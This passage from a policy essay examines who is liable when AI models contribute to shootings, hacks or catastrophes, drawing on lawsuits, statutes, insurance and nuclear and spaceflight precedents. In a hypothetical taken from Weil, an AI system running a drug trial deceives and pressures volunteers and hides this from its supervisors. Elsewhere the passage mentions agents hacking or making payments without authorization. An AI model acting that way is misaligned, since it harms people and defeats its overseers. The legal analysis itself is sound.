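(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

if the attacker would have tried anyway and the model never spoiled an attempt that would have worked. For the burglar whose telephone coaching raised his chances from 10 to 40 percent, the share is 75 percent, so a homeowner could probably win. If the coaching had raised his chances from 30 to 40 percent, the share would be only 25 percent, and every homeowner might lose even though the coaching had caused a quarter of the burglaries.

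The model thus has to more than double the chance of success. In the laboratory trial with novices, chatbots multiplied that chance by an estimated factor of about 1.4 on a typical task, which would make the model responsible for 29 percent of successes. At the top of the plausible range, 2.62, the share would be 62 percent. These figures can't settle a real case, but they show how a developer might win in court after contributing to many deaths.

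In its public answer to the Florida State suits, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual responses that people could find widely on the internet, which is partly a claim that the uplift was negligible. PBS reports that state authorities said ChatGPT told the gunman what time and place would maximize victims. That advice may be harder to find online than a gun's operating instructions. The formula also doesn't cover suits, such as the Adams estate's, that accuse a chatbot of giving someone the motive, because the person might never have attacked anyone without the chatbot.

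The claimant must also prove that there was an attack. James Gates sued OpenAI in 2026, saying that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for insufficient evidence. He can still sue because a civil court requires less certainty than a criminal one, but he has to prove that she attacked him before he can hold OpenAI liable.

Even when the model made a difference, the developer can argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The argument usually fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lobby lock can't avoid liability for a theft from a tenant just because a burglar committed it.

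A developer that publishes a warning about weapons or hacking will have a harder time claiming later that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. This is fair to the victim, but it gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer a vaguer warning.

A Florida jury has held a technology company partly liable for a bystander's death despite a user's serious mistake. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.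 Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

But McGee was careless and did not mean to kill anyone, and nobody disputed that his car was a product. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will divide blame between a company and its user, but weaker evidence that it would do so after a deliberate massacre.

When an agent acts without authorization, there may be no human criminal to blame. The injured person has to find out whose agent it was and whether the developer's model or the customer's instructions were at fault. A small business may have to hire someone to do that.

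### Which losses count, and where

OpenAI has asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to move to Canada. It says that much of the evidence about causation is there, along with police officers, mental-health providers and school officials (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the request on December 17.

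Where a case is heard could matter more than any argument about chatbots. The families' lawyers say Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and relatives of a wrongfully killed child usually receive nothing under British Columbia's law. A family there could prove every step of its case and still receive very little.

The plaintiffs also suffered different kinds of loss. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) describes suits from students and teachers who, according to their lawyer, witnessed the killings and the efforts to save lives. Courts often restrict claims for purely psychological harm, so some of these plaintiffs may find it harder to win damages than a pupil who was shot. The provincial government wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

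Cyberattacks often cause financial loss without injuring anyone or breaking anything. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate people for such losses if they had no contract with the defendant. If an attack disrupted the town's water supply, a resident who drank contaminated water could have a claim, while a café that closed for a week might not.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets some victims sue for financial losses, but it generally requires the hacker to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Ohm told senators that such requirements, written for human perpetrators, may limit the use of hacking laws against AI agents. If the agent has no intention that the law recognizes and its developer intended only a test, the victim may find that nobody committed the offense.

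A court can sometimes protect a non-user before any loss occurs. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had suspended his account the day before, and a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An order like this works only if the likely victim can name the likely attacker, which the household with the endangered water supply can't do.

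### Speech, products and Section 230

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible product, and that conversations with a chatbot are protected speech under the First Amendment. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) partly supports both arguments. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it, and because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court feared that the threat of liability might make publishers avoid useful subjects.

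The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use one. A chatbot that explains how locks work resembles the book, but an agent that opens the lock is a tool, and it would be strange for its developer to defend a break-in as free speech. Putnam, the guide's publisher, also hadn't written it, whereas an AI developer trains the model that composes the answer.

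A publisher can sometimes be liable to people harmed by a reader of its book. James Perry murdered three people in Maryland in 1993 after reading *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. An AI company will not make that concession, so the families in Florida and Tumbler Ridge can use the case to show that legal protection for speech has limits, but they can't rely on it to win.

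In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims about the design of Character.AI's app proceed in a suit over a teenage user's suicide, and said she wasn't ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In the Florida State litigation, one widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

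OpenAI has also asked the court to rule that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended some of their suits, the company asked the court in late November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a separate defense. Since 1996, it has protected websites from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For example, a forum usually isn't liable for a false accusation posted by a member. A chatbot writes a new answer, so its developer probably helped create the information and can't claim the protection as easily. The developer might reply that the facts came from the training data or the user's prompt, and courts haven't settled the point.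 Section 230 would help little after an agent's break-in, because the victim is complaining about the intrusion, not about anything published.

### How Congress closed the courts to victims of gun crime

Legislators can take away a non-user's claim. In 2005, after cities and shooting victims sued gun companies, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most suits against gun makers and sellers for harm from someone else's criminal use of a gun, even when the injured person never bought a gun or agreed to live near one.

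The act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on that exception when it sued American manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers who supplied drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act barred the suit. Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns illegally, but not that the manufacturers had actively helped them do so.

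Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School did better with the same exception. They sued the gun maker Remington under a Connecticut law over its marketing, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A narrow exception can therefore help victims whose evidence fits it.

Gun makers reasonably complained that lawsuits could make them pay for crimes they couldn't prevent. An AI developer can often do more, because it can watch for misuse and close an account after the sale. Copying the law that shields gun makers from these suits would protect AI companies that ignored signs of misuse, unless Congress wrote an exception for them. The shield wouldn't necessarily cover a break-in that an AI agent carried out on its own, because there may be no crime by a third party.

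### Bills that would widen liability

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to make it easier to hold companies liable for hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covered the bill on October 1.

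The bill would resolve Ohm's objection because its test concerns safeguards rather than the agent's intention. But the word "reasonable" keeps that test close to negligence, and the bill would do little for someone injured by a weapon or a shooting.

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI could not defeat that claim by arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product. The injured person would still have to prove a defect and causation, which is harder in the shooting cases than showing that a chatbot is a product.

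### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. To claim damages under it, an injured person doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer or proof that the manufacturer was careless.

Only human beings can claim for their own losses. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property or data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. A woman who fell ill from contaminated water might have a claim, but Hugging Face or a dental practice that lost its patient records would not.

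The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a developer whose defective software let a hacker in wouldn't escape liability just because the hacker committed a crime.

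It is less clear that a dangerous answer from a chatbot makes the software defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's top court ruled against an Austrian reader whose newspaper had run a column telling her to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will probably compare a chatbot's answer to that column, and claimants will reply that the software produced the answer.

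A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove fault and causation in negligence-style claims. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a European firm in Hugging Face's position has to rely on its own country's law.

### Safe harbors

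Some proposals would protect developers who follow approved safety practices. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense against suits for injury or property damage. Bills often change before they become law, so an assessor should read the enacted text to see whether certification affects an injured person's claim.

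Illinois considered a broader liability shield in SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. As introduced, the bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In 2026, Illinois passed a different frontier safety bill, SB 315.

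A safe harbor could make people safer if the required practices were demanding and companies adopted them to gain protection. Small developers would also know in advance what the law required. But the injured person, who has no part in this bargain between the developer and the state, loses a claim. The RISE Act, a 2025 federal proposal, would have protected developers from many suits over errors that occurred when professionals used their models, if the developers published certain information about the models. A patient hurt by a doctor's use of AI might then have been able to sue only the doctor, even if the developer could have prevented the error more cheaply.

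A less drastic law would let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but allow the injured person to prove otherwise. A family with evidence that the certifier missed a danger, or that the developer changed the model after certification, could still present it to a jury.

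## Where liability fails for very large harms

Suppose the jury believes the family and the developer pays in full. Some people would say the developer has now done right by its victims and may run the same risk next year on the same terms, while others would say it has only paid damages. This disagreement matters even when the developer can pay, before we consider harms too large for anyone to pay for.

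### Taking with permission and taking at a price

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without your agreement if they pay an amount set by a court or another public body. A house has both kinds of protection. Your neighbor can't take it without your agreement, but the government can take it for a road and pay the market price, even if you would have asked for twice as much.

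Calabresi and Melamed use a park to explain why we need liability rules. A town's 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, for a park on land that its 1,000 owners value at $8 million. Everybody could gain from the sale, but a few owners may block it by holding out for a bigger share of the extra $2 million. If the town can take the land and compensate the owners, the holdouts lose their veto. The problem would be worse for drivers under a property rule, since they would have to agree with every pedestrian on the price of a possible injury before setting out.

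However, we don't let a thief simply pay for what he took. Calabresi and Melamed say that society adds an "undefinable kicker" to the price, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will. The thief could have asked first, since he knew what he would take and from whom.

An AI developer is somewhere between the driver and the thief. It knows it is about to release a model and may know the model can break into water systems, but it usually doesn't know which town would be attacked. That is a reason for a liability rule. But Calabresi and Melamed also say the law should forbid some transactions outright. If selling land to a polluter would injure so many neighbors that no buyer would ever pay the full cost, they think it wasteful to set up a system to charge him. A release with a serious chance of causing an epidemic may be that kind of transaction.

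In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we don't let people do whatever they like to others as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer was that many people would live in fear without being compensated for it. If a man were free to break someone's arm next month and pay for it, everyone he might choose would spend the month dreading it, but he would compensate only the person whose arm he broke. Nozick also objected that full compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so the person who harmed them keeps all the gain, whereas a willing seller would have asked for a share.

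Nozick thought that banning every risk would restrict people too much, and that when we forbid someone a normal activity because it is dangerous in his case, we may owe him compensation. His example was an epileptic who isn't allowed to drive. A developer who is forbidden to release a model might claim similar compensation, but releasing a model that can help people build weapons isn't a normal part of anyone's life.

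The best argument that liability treats victims fairly starts from Fletcher's one-way risks. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites scholars who recommend strict liability for AI on that basis. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar comparison, using the examples of a neighbor's dynamite and pet tiger. The developer keeps the profits from a release, so making it pay for the injuries stops it from passing its costs to people who may have gained nothing.

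The opposing view is that liability only sets a price for the wrong. As *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, a liability rule lets someone who values a thing more than its owner does force its transfer and pay damages. Economists may see that as an advantage, but it means that a rich enough developer could endanger the household's water supply and budget for the damages.

A legislature that permits the release of an AI system can reasonably require the developer to pay for any harm the system causes. But paying people for harm doesn't mean they consented to the risk, and a developer that can't pay doesn't meet even that requirement.

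### Companies that can't lose more than they have

In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how judgment-proof companies, which couldn't pay all the damages a court might award, decide how careful to be.

Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removes the risk is worth its cost to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 1 percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it will reject the precaution.

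Now suppose the victims have only a 50 percent chance of proving that the model caused the harm. The developer expects to pay $0.25 billion, while the expected harm is still $10 billion. In general, with a chance *p* of disaster, a chance *q* of proof, assets *A* and harm *H*, the expected payment is

*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*).

| Developer's assets | Expected payment if proof is certain | Expected payment if proof succeeds half the time | Does it buy the $1 billion precaution? |
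|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | Only if proof is certain |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

Even the developer with $300 billion would reject a $4 billion precaution, although it would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

Developers have even less financial reason to take precautions that only make a disaster smaller. If the developer with $50 billion spent $1 billion to limit the harm to $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, society would save an expected $9 billion, but the developer would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. Weil argues that companies in general have no further financial reason to care how much larger a harm gets once it is large enough to bankrupt them.

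The victims in this example would receive at most five cents for each dollar they lost. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* notes that large companies facing extensive injury claims have often gone bankrupt, leaving claimants with a small fraction of the value of their claims.

AI developers vary widely in how much they could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which of them could survive a $20 billion judgment. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many of the startups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. The leading startups have grown enormously since then, so an assessor would need current accounts. But a high valuation doesn't mean a startup could pay. Investors might sell their shares after it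 caused a catastrophe, and much of its value lies in software and in employees who can leave.

Trout also came to doubt that a shortage of assets is the main reason developers take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, since the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, richer developers would compensate more victims without necessarily being more careful.

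### Victims and defendants that courts can't reach

The table applies only if somebody is left to sue. Relatives can usually claim for a death, but an epidemic may kill them too. In many American states, relatives' damages mostly reflect the income and support they have lost, so the death of a retired man with no dependents may cost a defendant very little.

Living victims may not know they have a claim. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in a program and write malware that exploits it. The victim and their insurer may never learn that AI was involved. If such an attack caused the household's water supply to fail, the water company might recover the malware without finding out who wrote it or which model they used.

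Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor misuse or withdraw the model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks that Meta could still be liable if terrorists modified one of its open-weight models and used it to build a biological weapon. But the threat of that lawsuit can affect only Meta's decision to publish and the precautions it takes beforehand. Whoever removes the safeguards afterward may be anonymous or unable to pay damages.

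Weil also describes a chain of events that he thinks no court would trace back to Meta. Chinese developers learn from Meta's open model and catch up with the leading companies, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. He concludes that some direct regulation of open-weight models may be necessary.

National borders can keep victims from collecting damages even when everyone knows who is responsible. A family in Ohio could win a lawsuit against a developer whose staff and money are all abroad, and collect nothing. Weil would like countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's judgments under a treaty, but he admits that this may not be practical.

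A foreign government might also steal a model and use it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing a rule from nuclear power, under which operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate. This would give developers good reason to guard their models, but it wouldn't help much if, as Weil fears, AI companies can't keep out a determined state.

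### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal for fixing liability is to make developers pay for a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens. If a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

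American courts would probably refuse to award that much now. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they distrust awards that are many times the victim's loss. The multiple here is 200, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above single-digit multiples would satisfy the Constitution. Weil points out that some precedents allow high multiples and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a legislature can't overrule the constitutional limit.

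The award also depends heavily on the estimate of 0.2 percent. If the jury chose 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would be $200 million. At 2 percent they would be $20 billion, which could bankrupt the developer and leave part of the award unpaid. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems less speculative. But a jury needs a specific figure to set the award, while a regulator can require better containment without deciding whether the right estimate is 0.02 or 2 percent.

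Weil's scheme also needs enough near misses that victims can sue over. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments produces a harm that victims can trace and prove, a $2 billion award adds only $200 million to the expected cost of each deployment. Courts would have to award $20 billion to raise that expected cost to $2 billion. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such near misses are rare, although he sees no strong reason to expect that.

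Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that warn of a catastrophe without preventing the catastrophe itself. Weil concedes this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts give heavy weight to whether measures that reduce the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. For example, a developer that taught a model never to lie in clinical trials might have done little to stop it from lying elsewhere.

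It is also odd for a hundred people to collect $2 billion for a danger to everybody. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes directing part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. That would be fairer to the household, which was also exposed to the larger risk.

### Compulsory insurance

Harvard College (2026), advertising a talk by Weil in February 2026, described his framework as combining punitive damages and strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model without either buying a policy or showing enough capital to cover itself. Insurers charge premiums before anything goes wrong, so even a founder who thinks the risk is imaginary has to pay for it.

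Insurance can't replace liability, however. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, warns that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If an injured outsider has no claim against the developer, the developer's liability insurer has nothing to pay.

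The amount of available cover is a more serious limit. Trout found that the best-insured companies combine several policies to reach perhaps $20 billion. With the developer's $50 billion in assets, victims could collect $70 billion. At a fair price, the insurance would cost $0.2 billion, and the developer would still expect to lose $0.5 billion of its own. Because the total of $0.7 billion is less than the $1 billion precaution, the developer would still reject the precaution unless the insurer required it. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, and the hypothetical disaster would consume nearly all of it.

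In late 2025, very few insurance policies explicitly covered harm from AI. Trout reported that insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far.

| Type of policy | Harm from AI that it might cover |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | An agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes an unauthorized payment |
| Commercial general liability | An agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property |
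| Cyber | In unusual cases, an agent creates a security flaw or makes a data breach worse |

Trout thought existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The developer's insurance might therefore not cover an attack on the household's water supply. Policies also cap the payment for a single event, usually far below their overall limit.

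Some insurers had begun to exclude AI altogether, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, was preparing an exclusion for generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also describes insurers pulling back from AI. But according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, startups including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch were competing to help price AI risks and offer dedicated cover. Moody's, which builds risk models for insurers, thinks insurers can cope if AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies. It also discusses an extinction scenario, which the insurance industry would not survive.

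Insurers might still make developers more careful by inspecting them and refusing to cover reckless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it, because of what happened with cyber insurance. Insurers lacked data on attacks, and many judged a customer's security from a questionnaire that missed important technical details. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the records.

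Tech Policy Press is more positive about that history and credits nervous insurers with making it standard to require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require this, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. There is even less such evidence for AI agents and biological weapons.

Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks. He would require a few major developers to buy it, preferably from a specialized insurer that they own jointly, and would not let them insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. A single insurer could refuse a careless developer without fear of losing it to a competitor. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. His proposal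 is worth trying alongside independent inspections, but cyber insurance's record is a good reason not to replace those inspections with an insurer's approval.

### Pooled cover for nuclear accidents

The United States has run a compulsory insurance scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant owners buy $500 million of private cover for harm outside the site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor has to contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors.

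The second layer therefore comes to 95 × $158 million, or about $15 billion, on top of the first $500 million. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to just over $16 billion. No American accident has exhausted the first layer. If one exhausted both layers, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports that the act now runs until the end of 2065.

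Victims of a large nuclear accident might wait a long time for their money. The Congressional Research Service gives a limit on contributions of $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting them in full would take more than six years.

The pool gives each owner a reason to worry about the other owners' reactors. In his earlier paper, Trout writes that the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI industry group seems unlikely to do this today, but shared financial liability would give it a motive.

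Trout proposes a similar arrangement for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what it could otherwise pay. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, without making them more careful. If someone guaranteed payment of the full $200 billion, the developer in our example would face an expected cost of $2 billion and would take the $1 billion precaution.

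The commercial market could supply only about a tenth of that $200 billion. In a pool of five developers, each would have to raise $36 billion to cover the remaining $180 billion, perhaps just after a disaster had scared away their investors. Nuclear owners can spread a much smaller bill over 95 reactors.

For still larger disasters, Trout proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and letting it charge developers a premium based on the risk. For the $800 billion above his cap, a 1 percent risk would mean a premium of $8 billion. The government could collect this without waiting for a near miss and spend it on safety research, but officials would still have to estimate the risk.

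Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that we know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people, not to prevent catastrophes. Kierans and colleagues also note that capping liability doesn't limit the harm. But even without a legal cap, a developer can pay only until it goes bankrupt, so victims could receive more under a high cap backed by available funds.

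A legal cap on liability also limits the compensation that people living near the danger can claim. The Supreme Court upheld the cap for nuclear accidents in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages exceeded it. Residents near American reactors can at least vote for Congress. An AI law on the same model could limit the claims of foreigners who have no vote and no similar promise.

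### When liability deters useful work

Heavy liability can also lead companies to stop selling products that protect people. In the early 1980s, American parents began suing the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a program, funded by a tax on vaccines, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

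The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar effect in medical implants. When a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and inventors patented fewer new implants than expected from the trend in other medical devices. This is probably the best evidence for the objection, because an AI developer also supplies a general-purpose product to thousands of businesses. If one of them goes bankrupt after an accident, its victims will look for someone richer to sue, such as the developer.

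Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability also raises prices, because companies have to buy insurance for injuries that many people's health insurance already covers. Customers could end up worse off even if the products became somewhat safer. This argument is weaker for the household, which may buy nothing from the developer.

Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a release is worth $12 billion to society, earns the developer $5 billion and causes $10 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 billion, so it won't release the model. Weil would solve this by subsidizing the public benefits and keeping the developer liable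 for the harm. This is better than excusing the developer, provided the government pays the subsidy.

*Litigating Catastrophe* distinguishes lawsuits against people who create a catastrophic risk from lawsuits against people who try to reduce it, and warns that suing the second group can make the danger worse. For example, a developer that lets small water companies use its model to search for flaws may earn almost nothing from them. If one wrong repair could cost the developer billions, its lawyers will tell it to stop.

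But the same developer may also be selling the public a model that can attack those water companies. Lawmakers could limit its liability for careful repair work without limiting it for attacks made with the public version. Courts would sometimes struggle to tell which version had caused the damage, so the developer would have to keep separate records for each.

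## A worked assessment of one model release

American law already has separate rules for people who choose a dangerous technology and people who merely live near it. A passenger on a private rocket signs a consent form. Because a farmer whose field lies under the rocket's path doesn't sign one, the law limits how much danger the operator may put him in and requires the operator to carry insurance against hurting him.

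### Passengers and people on the ground

The United States Code's *License applications and requirements* lets a company carry a private passenger into space only after it has described the risks in writing, including the safety record of that type of vehicle. Before taking any money, it must also say that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The passenger then gives written informed consent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, checks that the company has met these requirements. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, operators must present technical information so that passengers can readily understand it, and let them ask questions.

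Congress leaves much of the passenger's safety to that consent. Until January 1, 2028, regulators can restrict a vehicle's design to protect the people aboard only if the design feature has already caused a serious injury or death on a licensed flight, or contributed to an event that nearly caused one. Under the statute, this restriction does not limit the government's power to protect the public.

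The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* allows a rocket launch only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is no more than 0.0001 and no member of the public faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. Suppose a rocket has a one-in-50 chance of breaking up, and the debris would cause 0.004 casualties on average because most of it would land in the sea. The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.004, or 0.00008, which is below the 0.0001 limit. Over a region with ten times as many people, it would be 0.0008, and the operator couldn't launch.

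Under a separate rule, if a foreseeable failure would cause an average of more than 0.001 casualties if it happened, the operator needs either a way to end the flight safely or a record of reliability that satisfies the FAA. The rocket in the example would need one of these even over the sea.

Section 50914 of the same title of the United States Code requires the operator to insure against claims by outsiders or show that it could pay them. The government sets the amount by estimating the "maximum probable loss", up to a cap of $500 million or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. For losses above the required amount, the Code provides for federal payments of up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, unless the operator's willful misconduct caused the harm.

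Section 50914 also requires passengers and the companies involved in a launch to waive injury claims against one another. For passengers, this requirement lasts until September 30, 2028. The farmer is not a party to the waiver, so he can still sue.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), no commercial human spaceflight mission had killed a passenger or a member of the public by May 2025, although a 2014 test flight killed a crew member. That record is encouraging but can't show that operators are meeting the limit, which allows one expected casualty in 10,000 launches.

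### Britain's limits for workers and the public

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates danger from work, also protects outsiders more strictly than workers. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets the tolerable limit for a substantial group of workers at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for outsiders, whom an industry may endanger only for society's wider benefit. The American launch rules also allow people working nearby at the launch site ten times the individual risk they allow the public.

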